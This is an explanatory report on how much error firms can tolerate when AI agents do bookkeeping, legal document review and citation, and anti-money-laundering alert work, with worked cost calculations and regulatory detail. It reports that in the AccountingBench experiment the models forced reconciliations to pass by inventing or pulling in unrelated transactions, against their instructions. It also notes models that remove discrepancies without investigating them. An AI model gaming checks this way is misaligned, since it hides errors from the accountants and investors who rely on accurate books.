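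A fixed threshold also invites abuse. The SEC said at the time that some companies were increasingly using "immaterial" adjustments to manage their reported earnings. If anything under 5% were safe, a manager could overstate profit by 4.9% whenever she needed to. Its staff therefore told companies not to assume that small deliberate misstatements are immaterial.

Companies also have to consider misstatements separately and together. Several errors that are immaterial on their own may be material together, and an error that recurs every year may become material over time. If revenue is materially overstated, the accounts are misleading even if expenses are overstated by the same amount and profit is correct.

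Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, studied letters between the SEC and companies about accounting errors. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers judged an error immaterial although it exceeded the 5%-of-earnings threshold, often by a large margin. The managers tended to admit this and argue that other considerations mattered more. These cases may not be typical, because the SEC had asked questions about them.

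American law separately requires a listed company's internal records to be accurate "in reasonable detail". The SEC staff's interpretation of this standard is close to the break-even rule. A company needn't spend heavily to correct small misstatements, and insignificant errors from routine systems generally don't breach the standard. But if a correction costs little, leaving a known error in place is unlikely to be reasonable. AI could therefore make finance less tolerant of error, because companies would have no excuse for leaving small mistakes that an agent could correct cheaply.

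A company can calculate an approval limit from its own costs because the limit protects its own money. A material misstatement may mostly harm investors and lenders, which is a good reason for the standard for what counts as material to come from outside the company.

### A year of bookkeeping by AI

Keeping the accounts within these tolerances is much easier for one month than for a year. Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, showed this in 2025 with an experiment called AccountingBench. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), Penrose used a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Models had to close the books for each month in turn by recording the month's transactions, reconciling them with outside records such as bank statements, and settling the next month's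 opening balances. Penrose compared their results with a certified public accountant's.

After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Over the following months, the gap grew to more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Adding another 1% each month would have put the models about 12% out after a year, so they must have done worse in later months than in the first.

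Each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so small errors grew. The models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before working out what the source data meant, and then had difficulty undoing the mistakes. Suppose a model records a $12,000 annual insurance premium entirely as a January expense. January's profit is $11,000 too low, and in February there is no prepaid insurance balance to cover that month's $1,000 expense. If the model then records a fictitious second premium to fill the gap, the books contain two errors, and each seems to explain the other.

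Penrose had built in reconciliation checks, but the models found ways to pass them. In passages quoted by readers on frontpage, a technology news discussion site, Penrose explained that models could make the totals agree by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones, which its instructions had explicitly forbidden. Human bookkeepers do this too, and call the invented figure a plug. A plug is worse than the difference it hides, because an accountant will investigate a $3,000 gap but will probably move on if the books balance. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells software for financial decisions, told Mills (2026), in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, that the industry should worry most about agents making errors that look right.

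### How newer models do

Models have improved greatly since Penrose's experiment. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, gave 12 junior accountants simplified versions of four accounting tasks. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts, each in less than ten minutes. On well-defined tasks of this length, an accountant who checks the agent's work may well be less accurate than the agent.

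AI models still struggle with longer and messier work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), from which Barton took his tasks, has 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions, for ten fictional companies at the end of a month. Claude Fable 5, the best of nine models in July 2026, met 56.4% of the marking criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts. These figures understate how models would do on ordinary bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues chose companies whose tasks three leading models had found hard. The best score has since risen to 71.5% on a 100-task version, but Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that agents cannot reliably close the books.

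Most of the errors in *APEX-Accounting* are errors of judgement. Among 74 failures by the three best models, none involved misusing a tool, and reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of failures, depending on the model. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the organisation could not spend without it. The sum is small, but spending a donor's money without authority is a breach even when the amount falls below a percentage threshold.

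Another case shows why reconciliation alone is a poor test. A model had to compare a law firm's list of costs paid on behalf of clients with the firm's main ledger. Both showed a balance of zero, so the model reported that the ledger needed no adjustment. But the firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as its own expenses, when they should have been included in both balances. The model had never opened the document that explained how to treat the fees.

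Better feedback helps a model get the totals right but may make it worse at detecting other problems. In *FinBalance* (2026), a test of preparing balance sheets from several documents, the best of six models got 46% of them exactly right. When ordinary accounting software calculated the differences and returned them to the models, scores rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying inconsistencies in the source documents. They may have been removing the differences instead of finding their causes, which is roughly what went wrong in Penrose's experiment.

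A test on real books gave a more encouraging result, though it covered only one company. Kurkiewicz (2026), in *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, had a freely downloadable model prepare a British firm's quarterly value-added tax return. The model entered 59 transactions in 68 minutes, for $2.73 of computing, and its figure for the net tax due was seven pence off the one people had prepared. People had already found the invoices and written notes on anything the documents didn't explain. A net figure can also be nearly right because errors cancel out, so it is weaker evidence than a correct set of entries.

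None of these newer tests runs for a full year, so they cannot show whether current models would still drift as Penrose's did. A company can limit the problem by having an accountant correct the books at the end of each month, before the next month's entries build on them. Anyone can reverse a wrong entry in minutes while the month is still open, but correcting it becomes expensive once the company has published its accounts or filed a tax return. An agent could therefore post routine entries all month without approval if an accountant reviews them before the close.

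The reviewer should not look only at large entries, because an entry invented to close a gap in the accounts is only as large as the gap, which may be small. Tracing a random sample of small entries to real invoices or bank records would expose invented ones. Separation of duties works only if the second checker is likely to notice what the first one missed. A second AI model is therefore an imperfect substitute for a human reviewer, because different models often make the same mistake. On one task in *APEX-Accounting*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of a new lease as the total for the whole company.

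The agent also needs an approved way to handle amounts it cannot explain. Bookkeepers usually put these in a suspense account, where they stay visible until someone resolves them. If the agent may post a $3,000 difference to suspense and ask about it, it has less reason to invent a transaction, and the accountant knows where to start looking. Staff accountants constantly ask other people questions, but Benchek and colleagues left out tasks that require this.

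## Legal: document review, privilege and court filings

A legal department may accept thousands of errors in one task and none in another, even within the same lawsuit. Suppose a supplier sues the retailer in an American court over a cancelled order of coats. The retailer's lawyers have to search its files for documents the supplier is entitled to see, withhold those that contain legal advice, and write arguments for the judge. AI can help with all three tasks. The judge may well accept a search that misses a fifth of the relevant documents, but she won't accept a filing that cites even one invented case.

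### Searching a million documents

American litigants must hand over relevant documents when the other side asks for them, a process called discovery. A large company may have millions of emails to search, so lawyers often use technology-assisted review, in which people decide which documents in a small set are relevant and software extends those decisions to the rest (Bauer, 2018). In many versions, the lawyers then read the documents the software ranks highest, and the software learns from their decisions. They repeat this cycle until few new relevant documents turn up.

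Lawyers judge the result mainly by recall, the share of relevant documents that the search found. They also look at elusion, the share of discarded documents that were relevant. Suppose the retailer has 1,000,000 documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The software retrieves 120,000, and 80,000 of those are relevant.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 80,000 | 40,000 | 120,000 |
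| Discarded | 20,000 | 860,000 | 880,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 80,000/100,000, or 80%. Elusion is 20,000/880,000, or about 2.3%. Both figures describe the same 20,000 missed documents, but an elusion of 2.3% sounds much better than missing 20%. Elusion is especially misleading when relevant documents are rare. If only 10,000 of the million were relevant and the software found none of them, elusion would be 1%.

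Elusion is still useful because lawyers can measure it. Nobody knows in advance how many documents are relevant, but a lawyer can read a random sample of 2,000 discarded documents. If she finds 45 relevant ones, elusion is about 2.25%, so the software missed an estimated 19,800 relevant documents and recall is about 80%. With a sample of that size, the true recall could easily be between 76% and 85%.

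American courts have no fixed minimum for recall. In *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation* (2012), one of the first disputes over this software, a Virginia judge let the defendants use it after they proposed a recall target of 75%. In 2018, an order in a price-fixing case about broiler chickens described recall of roughly 70% to 80% as consistent with, but not proof of, a high-quality review. Under the order, the number and nature of the missed documents also mattered.

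Lawyers used to search without any target, so even these targets, which may seem low, are stricter than the old practice. Bauer writes that courts assumed manual review was accurate and deferred to the lawyer's judgement unless the other side could show a problem. When lawyers began using software, judges and opponents asked for statistics, and at least one court then proposed the same tests for manual review. In 2011, Grossman and Cormack cast doubt on the old assumption when they found two methods of technology-assisted review, one based on rules and one on machine learning, to be more effective than having people read everything. Their study long predates today's language models, so it is not evidence of how well those models would do, but it does show that full human review is an imperfect standard to compare them with.

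The retailer could raise recall by reading the documents that the software discarded. At $1 per document, reading the 120,000 retrieved documents costs $120,000, or $1.50 for each relevant one. Reading the other 880,000 would cost $44 for each relevant document, even if the reviewers recognised every one, and few of those relevant documents are likely to be worth that much.

However, the supplier and the judge also need a say in the recall target, because the supplier bears most of the loss from a missed document. The retailer may even gain if the document would have helped the supplier's case. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore choose a very low recall.

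Recall also counts every document equally. An email in which a manager admits that the retailer had no right to cancel matters far more than a thousand delivery notes, and a search with 80% recall could still miss it. The supplier would do better to ask for a full manual search of that manager's emails from the month of the cancellation than to argue for 85% recall overall.

### Privileged documents and clawback orders

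Some relevant documents must not reach the supplier. Attorney-client privilege lets the retailer withhold confidential communications in which it sought or received legal advice. Suppose its lawyer wrote in an email that the supplier would probably win and that the retailer should settle for up to $400,000. If the retailer sends that email by mistake, the supplier has little reason to accept less.

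A party that hands over a privileged document generally waives the privilege, as the law firm Fredrikson explains, and can no longer keep the document out of the case. Federal Rule of Evidence 502 softens the consequences of accidental disclosure without changing which documents are privileged. U.S. Congress (2008) intended the rule to relieve litigants of the burden that a single mistake in discovery could otherwise impose.

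Under part (b) of the rule, the retailer keeps its privilege if the disclosure was inadvertent and the retailer took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct the error. The lawyers may then have to argue about whether their steps were reasonable. Part (d) avoids that argument by letting a federal court order in advance that disclosures connected with the case won't waive privilege, in that case or in any other federal or state proceeding. Lawyers often call this a clawback order, because it lets them demand the document back. According to the official note to the rule, quoted in McGuireWoods' *The Strange History of Rule 502 and Selective Waivers*, such an order can apply "irrespective of the care taken by the disclosing party".

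A clawback order makes errors less expensive, so less review is worth paying for. Suppose software has cleared 80,000 documents for release, but one in every 1,000 is privileged. A second look by a lawyer costs $2 per document and catches 80% of the privileged ones. Losing the privilege in a document costs the retailer $50,000 on average. Getting the document back reduces the loss to $2,000, which covers the lawyers' time and the risk that the supplier's lawyers have learned something from it. Suppose also that a judge applying part (b) would accept the second look as a reasonable step, but would not excuse a retailer that skipped it.

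| Expected cost per document | Without a second look | With a second look |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure always waives privilege | $50.00 | $12.00 |
| Rule 502(b) applies | $50.00 | $2.40 |
| Court has made a 502(d) order | $2.00 | $2.40 |

With a clawback order, the second look costs slightly more than it saves. It breaks even at an error rate of 2/(0.8 × 2,000), or 0.125%, compared with 0.005% if every disclosure waived the privilege.

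Under part (b), a second review is valuable even if the reviewer never catches anything, because the retailer can cite the review when it asks for a document back. In the example, a review that caught nothing would still cut the expected cost from $50 to $4 per document. Lawyers may therefore pay for a review mainly as evidence of care and have little reason to ask how well it works. A clawback order removes that incentive, and the retailer can then decide whether to pay for a review based on what it would catch.

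Some review is still worthwhile under the order. If 10% of the emails to and from the retailer's own lawyers are privileged, checking each email costs $2 and prevents an average loss of $160. Releasing an email that reveals the retailer's settlement limit also does damage that no court can undo, because the supplier's lawyers will still know the number after they return the email. A sensible policy would let the software release delivery notes and price lists without further checks, but require a lawyer to read anything written by a lawyer.

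The retailer should get the Rule 502(d) order before it relaxes its review. Favro reports in *Addressing the Shifting Landscape for Rule 502(d) Non-Waiver Orders* that some courts now refuse to issue one unless both sides agree, although the rule's text doesn't require this. If the supplier refused, the retailer would have to rely on Rule 502(b) and spend $160,000 reviewing the 80,000 documents a second time.

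AI tools can also expose a confidential document before they produce anything for a lawyer to review. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, says in *Misuse of AI* (2026) that entering client information into a public AI tool will probably breach confidentiality, and that the client may permanently lose privilege. Paid tools can also pose risks, depending on their terms and settings. Checking the tool's answer can't prevent or undo the exposure, so the legal department has to control which documents an agent can open and where it can send them, much as Terminal 3 keeps salary figures away from its payroll agent.

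### Why lawyers must check every citation

Lawyers have to verify the cases they cite in court filings, even if their AI system rarely makes mistakes. The SRA's notice requires solicitors to be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and supports the argument. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state court rule that similarly requires filers to verify that the authorities exist and that the citations are accurate.

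The break-even rule helps explain why the duty doesn't depend on the error rate. Suppose looking up a citation costs a lawyer $10 and catches 95% of fakes. If she files a fake one, there is a 50% chance that someone will notice and she will be fined $3,000. Counting only the fine, she should check citations when more than about 0.7% of them are fake. If her AI system invents 0.5% of them, she saves money by not checking. But about one in seven of her 30-citation briefs would then contain at least one fake and mislead the court.

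Much of the harm from fake citations falls on people other than the lawyer who files them. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January 2026 that fake citations waste the time and money of the other side and the court. They may also harm the reputations of judges whose names appear on opinions they never wrote. A fixed duty to check stops the lawyer from saving $10 at these people's expense, and it is fairly cheap to obey, at $300 for the whole brief.

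Lawyers can't avoid the duty by buying a specialised product. A 2025 paper by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that leading AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates include wrong statements of law and real cases that didn't support the claim, as well as fake cases. The tools tested are about two years old, but specialised tools still cause trouble in court. In April 2026, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers, when it dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a tool from the publisher of Westlaw.

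### Counting the fake citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known record of these errors. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, held 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. It leaves out fake citations that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the count can't be used to calculate an error rate.

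Many of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The database flagged a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. Among the 158 that listed a penalty or fee award of more than $1, the median was $3,000.

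New cases seem to be getting rarer. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The decline may be smaller than it looks, because some cases reach the database late. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries must be for decisions from earlier quarters.

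Better models should make invented cases rare, and software can easily check whether a case exists. Checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder because somebody has to read it. Charlotin's database lists ten fabricated cases and seven misrepresented ones in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made AI-invented citations famous in 2023. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. Asking the same system to confirm its own work provides little assurance.

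### How a correction changes the penalty

Judges punish concealment more severely than the original mistake. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided on 3 June 2026, the federal appeals court for the western United States fined the lawyers responsible for hallucinated material $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. The lawyers had filed a motion to correct their errors but had not disclosed in it that they had used AI. According to Vaquill AI, the court wrote that they might have deserved lighter sanctions if they had disclosed this and apologised. It told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and say where the error came from.

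The suspension probably cost the lawyers far more than the fine, so the $3,000 median greatly understates what a fake citation can cost. Losses also vary widely, and the largest sum against an American lawyer in Vaquill AI's analysis was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Someone had deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law they were supposed to support, and the court called this a coverup.

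A filing is partly reversible. A lawyer who finds a fake citation in her filing the next morning can withdraw it before the judge relies on it, and admitting the error promptly lowers the penalty. But the other side may find the error first. Her client may also be less affected than she is. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations, because they were right about the substance of the case.

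The SRA warns in its notice that supervisors may also breach their duties if a junior colleague's false citations reach a court without adequate review. Large firms have this problem too. The British firm Pinsent Masons referred itself to the SRA in 2026 after misleading the High Court with an AI system's search results, according to Slaughter and May.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512

In Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) explained how its model ethics rules apply to generative AI. The opinion isn't binding, but most states base their own rules on the ABA's. The ABA tells law firm managers to set clear policies on using AI, and lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter.

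The opinion lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all. She can test the tool by comparing its summaries of a smaller set with the contracts themselves, and rely on it for the rest if the summaries are accurate. Before she submits anything to a court, however, she must review the AI's output, including its analysis and citations, and correct any errors.

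For the contracts, the ABA allows much the same approach as the courts allow in document review, where lawyers test the tool on a sample and then rely on it. The ABA gives no minimum sample size or accuracy. By the same calculation as for the retailer's payments, a lawyer who checks 60 summaries and finds no mistakes can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below 5%. That may be enough if the retailer wants a rough idea of which leases end next year, but if it will lose a shop by missing one renewal date, the lawyer should check those dates in every lease.

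How the output is used matters as much as the type of document. Bloomberg Government's *Use Agentic AI Thoughtfully for Greatest Benefit in Legal Ops* (2025), an opinion piece by the lawyer Goli Mahdavi, contrasts a system that recommends contract terms, which she considers minimal risk, with one that enters into binding agreements by itself. The recommendation is low-risk only if somebody reads it critically before signing, because if managers sign whatever the system suggests, the two systems carry nearly the same risk.

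### Garfield.Law

The SRA went further in 2025 by authorising Garfield.Law, the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses pursue debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. It charges £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter threatening a claim, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. At those prices, even a debt of a few hundred pounds may be worth pursuing.

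A plumber with an unpaid bill uploads the invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the time limit for suing has passed and whether the debtor appears solvent, then advises the plumber whether he has a claim. If he chooses to send a letter, he first reviews the facts in it. Garfield then assesses the debtor's reply, requests any information it needs and drafts a response. If the debtor still doesn't pay, Garfield can issue a claim, request judgment if the debtor doesn't respond, and prepare the documents for trial. The client must approve each step.

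The SRA thought it important that the system cannot propose case law, which the regulator considers a high-risk area for language models. The exclusion also makes sense given who approves the work. A plumber can check the facts, since he knows whether he fixed the boiler and whether the customer paid, but he would be unlikely to spot a fake precedent.

Lawyers provide another check. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. At the launch, the firm's founder, Philip Young, monitored all the documents in live claims and planned to switch to risk-based sampling once he was confident in them. In April 2026, he said a lawyer still checked documents written by a language model before they went out (Thomas, 2026, *Future of law*). A rule-based program controls the overall process, and Young says this greatly reduces hallucinations.

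Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that by mid-2026, Garfield's clients had started more than 600 claims and recovered or resolved more than £500,000. The firm had also won its first trial, for a freelance consultant whose client owed her £7,000. Garfield prepared the claim, four witness statements and the trial documents, and a human barrister argued the case. Garfield was still limited to small claims. The win shows that its paperwork can hold up in a contested hearing, but we can't work out how often it makes mistakes from one trial and the total recovered.

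Young told Thomas that lawyers rarely need to change Garfield's work, and that a human reviewer may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He could be right, since a reviewer can introduce errors as well as remove them. But few changes could mean that the drafts are good or that the lawyers have stopped reading them closely. Garfield could find out by slipping drafts with known errors into the lawyers' queue and counting how many they catch. Young has a commercial interest in the answer, because £7.50 covers very little of a lawyer's time.

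The SRA authorised a second such firm, LawFairy, in February 2026. LawFairy assesses eligibility for visas and citizenship. Its program applies the immigration rules where they set objective criteria, and refers questions that need judgement, such as whether an applicant is credible, to a person. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, told Thomas that such a system might not recognise that a case falls under an exception. The case would then never reach a human reviewer. LawFairy therefore needs someone to sample the cases its program treated as routine, as litigators sample the documents their software discarded.

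## Compliance: money-laundering alerts and sanctions screening

Suppose the retailer's bank uses software to watch customers' accounts for signs of money laundering, which means disguising criminal proceeds as legitimate income. The software raises thousands of alerts, nearly all of them about innocent customers, and an AI agent could close most of them without an analyst. But if the agent closes an alert about a real launderer, nobody will complain, so the bank will discover the mistake only if it checks the closed alerts.

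### From alert to report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires American banks to keep records and report certain dealings to the government. They do this mainly through currency transaction reports, which cover large cash transactions, and suspicious activity reports, according to *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), a manual from the FDIC, a federal bank regulator.

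Alerts can come from employees as well as from software. A typical software rule flags a customer who makes several cash deposits just under $10,000 in one week, because banks have to report cash transactions above that amount. An analyst looks at the customer's history. If the customer is a florist and the week includes Valentine's Day, the analyst closes the alert. If the analyst can't explain the deposits, she passes the case to an investigator, and the bank decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. The bank usually has 30 days to file after detecting the suspicious facts.

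Most alerts are false positives. TechAhead, a software developer, cites a 2025 estimate by the research firm Everest Group that 85% to 95% of alerts from rule-based systems are false. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring* cites a 2025 study by the same firm for the claim that only 2% to 4% of alerts are serious. Both could be right if some of the 5% to 15% of alerts that aren't false deserve a closer look but not a report. Both companies sell alternatives to the old rules, though, so they have an interest in making the rules look bad. The estimates probably also depend on analysts' decisions, because when an analyst wrongly closes an alert, the bank records it as a false positive.

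According to TechAhead, a first-level review of an alert takes 30 to 45 minutes. At 30 minutes each, 10,000 alerts would take 5,000 hours, which is more than two analysts could work in a year.

### Why a missed sanctions match costs more

The law on money laundering allows for reasonable mistakes. A bank must focus its effort where the risk is highest, but it doesn't have to catch every launderer. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed to write this tolerance into its rules. Once a bank has properly set up its programme, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only over a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out (Subject to Inquiry, *Old Wine New Bottles*, 2026). Isolated, technical or immaterial failures would not be enough. FinCEN's director had described much the same policy in 2014. The Federal Reserve did not join the other banking agencies in April, but it proposed a matching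 rule in July.

Serious failures remain expensive. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in August 2026 for wilful violations, FinCEN's largest such penalty against a broker-dealer. Concealment is expensive too, as it is for lawyers. In July, New York's financial regulator fined Swedbank $50 million for withholding information from an investigation, rather than for the underlying conduct.

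American sanctions law is much stricter. Banks must not handle payments for the people and companies on lists kept by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. OFAC can impose a civil penalty even if the bank didn't know, and had no reason to know, that it was dealing with someone on a list. Lawyers call this strict liability. Good controls and prompt reporting of the violation can reduce the penalty, but neither is a complete defence.

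Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst's check costs $20 and catches 80% of the agent's wrong closures. If an isolated missed laundering case costs the bank $5,000, mostly for filing a late report and fixing whatever went wrong, checking the agent's closures is worthwhile only if more than 0.5% of them are wrong. If a missed sanctions match costs $250,000, the break-even rate is 0.01%, or one closure in 10,000. An agent that wrongly closes one alert in 1,500 could therefore close laundering alerts by itself, but not sanctions alerts.

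The $5,000 is only the bank's own loss. A missed report might let a gang of fraudsters keep its account and take another $100,000 from its victims. If the victims' losses count, the break-even rate falls to about 0.024%, and the bank should check the agent's closures after all. But a report only protects people if an investigator acts on it. If only one report in 20 would stop such a loss, missing a report does an average of $5,000 in harm to the public, and the break-even rate rises to 0.25%. The case for checking therefore depends heavily on how useful the reports are. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve and four other agencies published answers to common questions from banks, partly to help banks focus on the activity most valuable to law enforcement.

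Tolerating isolated failures also makes more sense for human analysts than for AI agents, because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes. Four wrongly closed alerts that all involve the same laundering method look much more like a systemic failure than four unrelated ones. The bank might then have to recheck every alert the agent had closed. At $20 each, rechecking 6,000 alerts would cost $120,000, before any fine.

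Banks can automate some sanctions screening despite strict liability, because sanctions alerts are often easier to resolve than money-laundering alerts. Many concern customers who merely share a name with someone on a list. If the listed man was born in 1951 and the bank has verified that its customer was born in 1998, a simple rule can close the alert with very little risk. If the customer's date of birth is missing, the alert should go to a person, who can hold the payment while she checks whether the customer is the man on the list.

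This may explain how the software company Bretton describes its products. Its *What ‘Bank-Grade’ Agentic AI Really Means* advertises up to 100% automation of first-level sanctions reviews, even though liability is harsher for sanctions. For transaction monitoring, it offers agents that prepare summaries for a person, who then makes the decision, and says they make first-level triage 83% faster. These figures measure labour saved, so a bank cannot tell from them how many true matches the software would close.

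### The same four mistakes can be 0.07% or 2%

Suppose the bank's system raises 10,000 alerts, of which 200 are truly suspicious. The agent closes 6,000 of the alerts and passes the other 4,000 to analysts. Four of the closed alerts are truly suspicious.

| What the bank measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong closures as a share of all alerts | 4 / 10,000 | 0.04% |
| Wrong closures as a share of closed alerts | 4 / 6,000 | 0.07% |
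| Wrong closures as a share of suspicious alerts | 4 / 200 | 2% |

The agent passes if the bank's risk tolerance is "no more than 0.1% of closures may be wrong", but fails if it is "miss no more than 1% of suspicious cases". If a committee approved a limit of "1% errors" without saying what it was a percentage of, the limit could mean either kind of error. Litigators have the same choice between elusion and recall, and elusion likewise makes the result sound better.

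The bank pays for checks one closure at a time, so it needs the share of closures that are wrong, 0.07%, to decide whether checking them is worth the money. But its legal duty is to detect and report suspicious activity, and the share of suspicious cases missed, 2%, better measures how well it does that. An agent that closed 6,000 alerts at random would miss 60% of the suspicious cases, even though only 2% of its closures would be wrong.

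The 0.07% error rate is also easy to lower without catching any more suspicious cases. Suppose the bank adds a badly designed rule that raises another 6,000 alerts, all harmless, and the agent closes every one. Its error rate among closed alerts halves to 0.03%, but it still misses the same four cases, which are 2% of all suspicious alerts.

Even the 2% leaves out suspicious activity that never raised an alert. If the monitoring system flags only half of the suspicious customers, neither the agent nor an analyst ever sees the other 200. The bank would gain far more by finding some of them than by perfecting the agent, and it could use some of the time the agent saves to test new monitoring rules.

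### The April 2026 guidance on models

Until April 2026, American banks tested much of this software under 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. That guidance covered model risk, the risk of harm from decisions based on a model's output. A 2021 statement dealt specifically with models for detecting money laundering. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced both. The OCC adopted the same guidance in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and withdrew its model risk handbook and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also adopted the new guidance.

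The agencies tell banks to put the most effort into highly material models. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's decisions. A bank can often measure exposure, for example by the size of the loan portfolio that a model covers. Purpose is a matter of judgement, but the agencies generally regard models that help a bank meet legal requirements as riskier. A model that ranks laundering alerts may therefore be highly material even though it doesn't handle the bank's own money. If a model is immaterial, the bank may need only to list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

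The agencies say they excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because it is novel and evolving rapidly. They also excluded simple rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Suppose the retailer's bank uses a fixed rule to raise alerts, a statistical model to rank them and an AI agent to close the least worrying ones. The guidance would cover the model but not the agent, even though only the agent can end an inquiry.

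The exclusion matters less than it might seem, because the guidance isn't binding even on the models it covers. The agencies won't criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act over broken laws or unsafe practices. They also expect banks to use their ordinary risk management to set controls for tools outside the guidance. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, supports removing a framework that didn't fit language models but objects that the agencies did not replace it. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results.

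In April, the agencies promised to ask banks for information about their use of generative and agentic AI. By June, examiners had begun to raise AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

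The most detailed follow-up is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework it issued to its examiners in November. The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, following a recent executive order. The framework suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure grow. It also suggests that banks may classify agents by those consequences, by how much agency the bank gives them and by how closely people oversee them. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

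The OCC also distinguishes prior review from active monitoring by someone who can intervene. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the choice may depend on reversibility and volume as well as on consequences. The volume of laundering alerts favours monitoring, since approving every closure would lose most of the time saved. But closures are only partly reversible, because an analyst can reopen an alert in seconds but cannot recover money that has since left the country.

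### Testing an agent that closes alerts

Vendors already sell AI systems that the OCC describes only in general terms. Unit21's *Agentic AI for AML Compliance* says that agents can handle first-level cases on their own while analysts take the escalations, edge cases and final decisions. The OCC sets no binding error limit or sample size for such a system, so each bank has to choose its own.

A sensible first step is to run the agent on old alerts that analysts have already decided. Experienced investigators would review every case where the agent and the analyst disagreed, and some where they agreed, since both may have missed the same thing. The bank could then let the agent close one kind of alert at a time and check a sample of those it closes.

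Checking a random 10% of closures would probably miss the problem in the example. A sample of 600 of the 6,000 closures has about a 66% chance of including none of the four wrong ones. If a sample that size contains no errors, the bank can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 0.5%, which allows up to 30 wrong closures. If the analysts had found the other 196 suspicious cases, the agent could have missed about 13% of the total even though the sample contained no errors.

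The bank can improve its chance of finding a wrong closure by reading the ones most likely to be wrong. Suppose three of the four wrong closures are among the 1,000 that the agent was least sure about. Reading 600 of those gives about a 94% chance of finding at least one. The bank should still read some closures at random, because an agent can also be confidently wrong. As the OCC's framework suggests, monitoring should cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. An agent with a 0.07% error rate could easily still miss one dangerous type of case.

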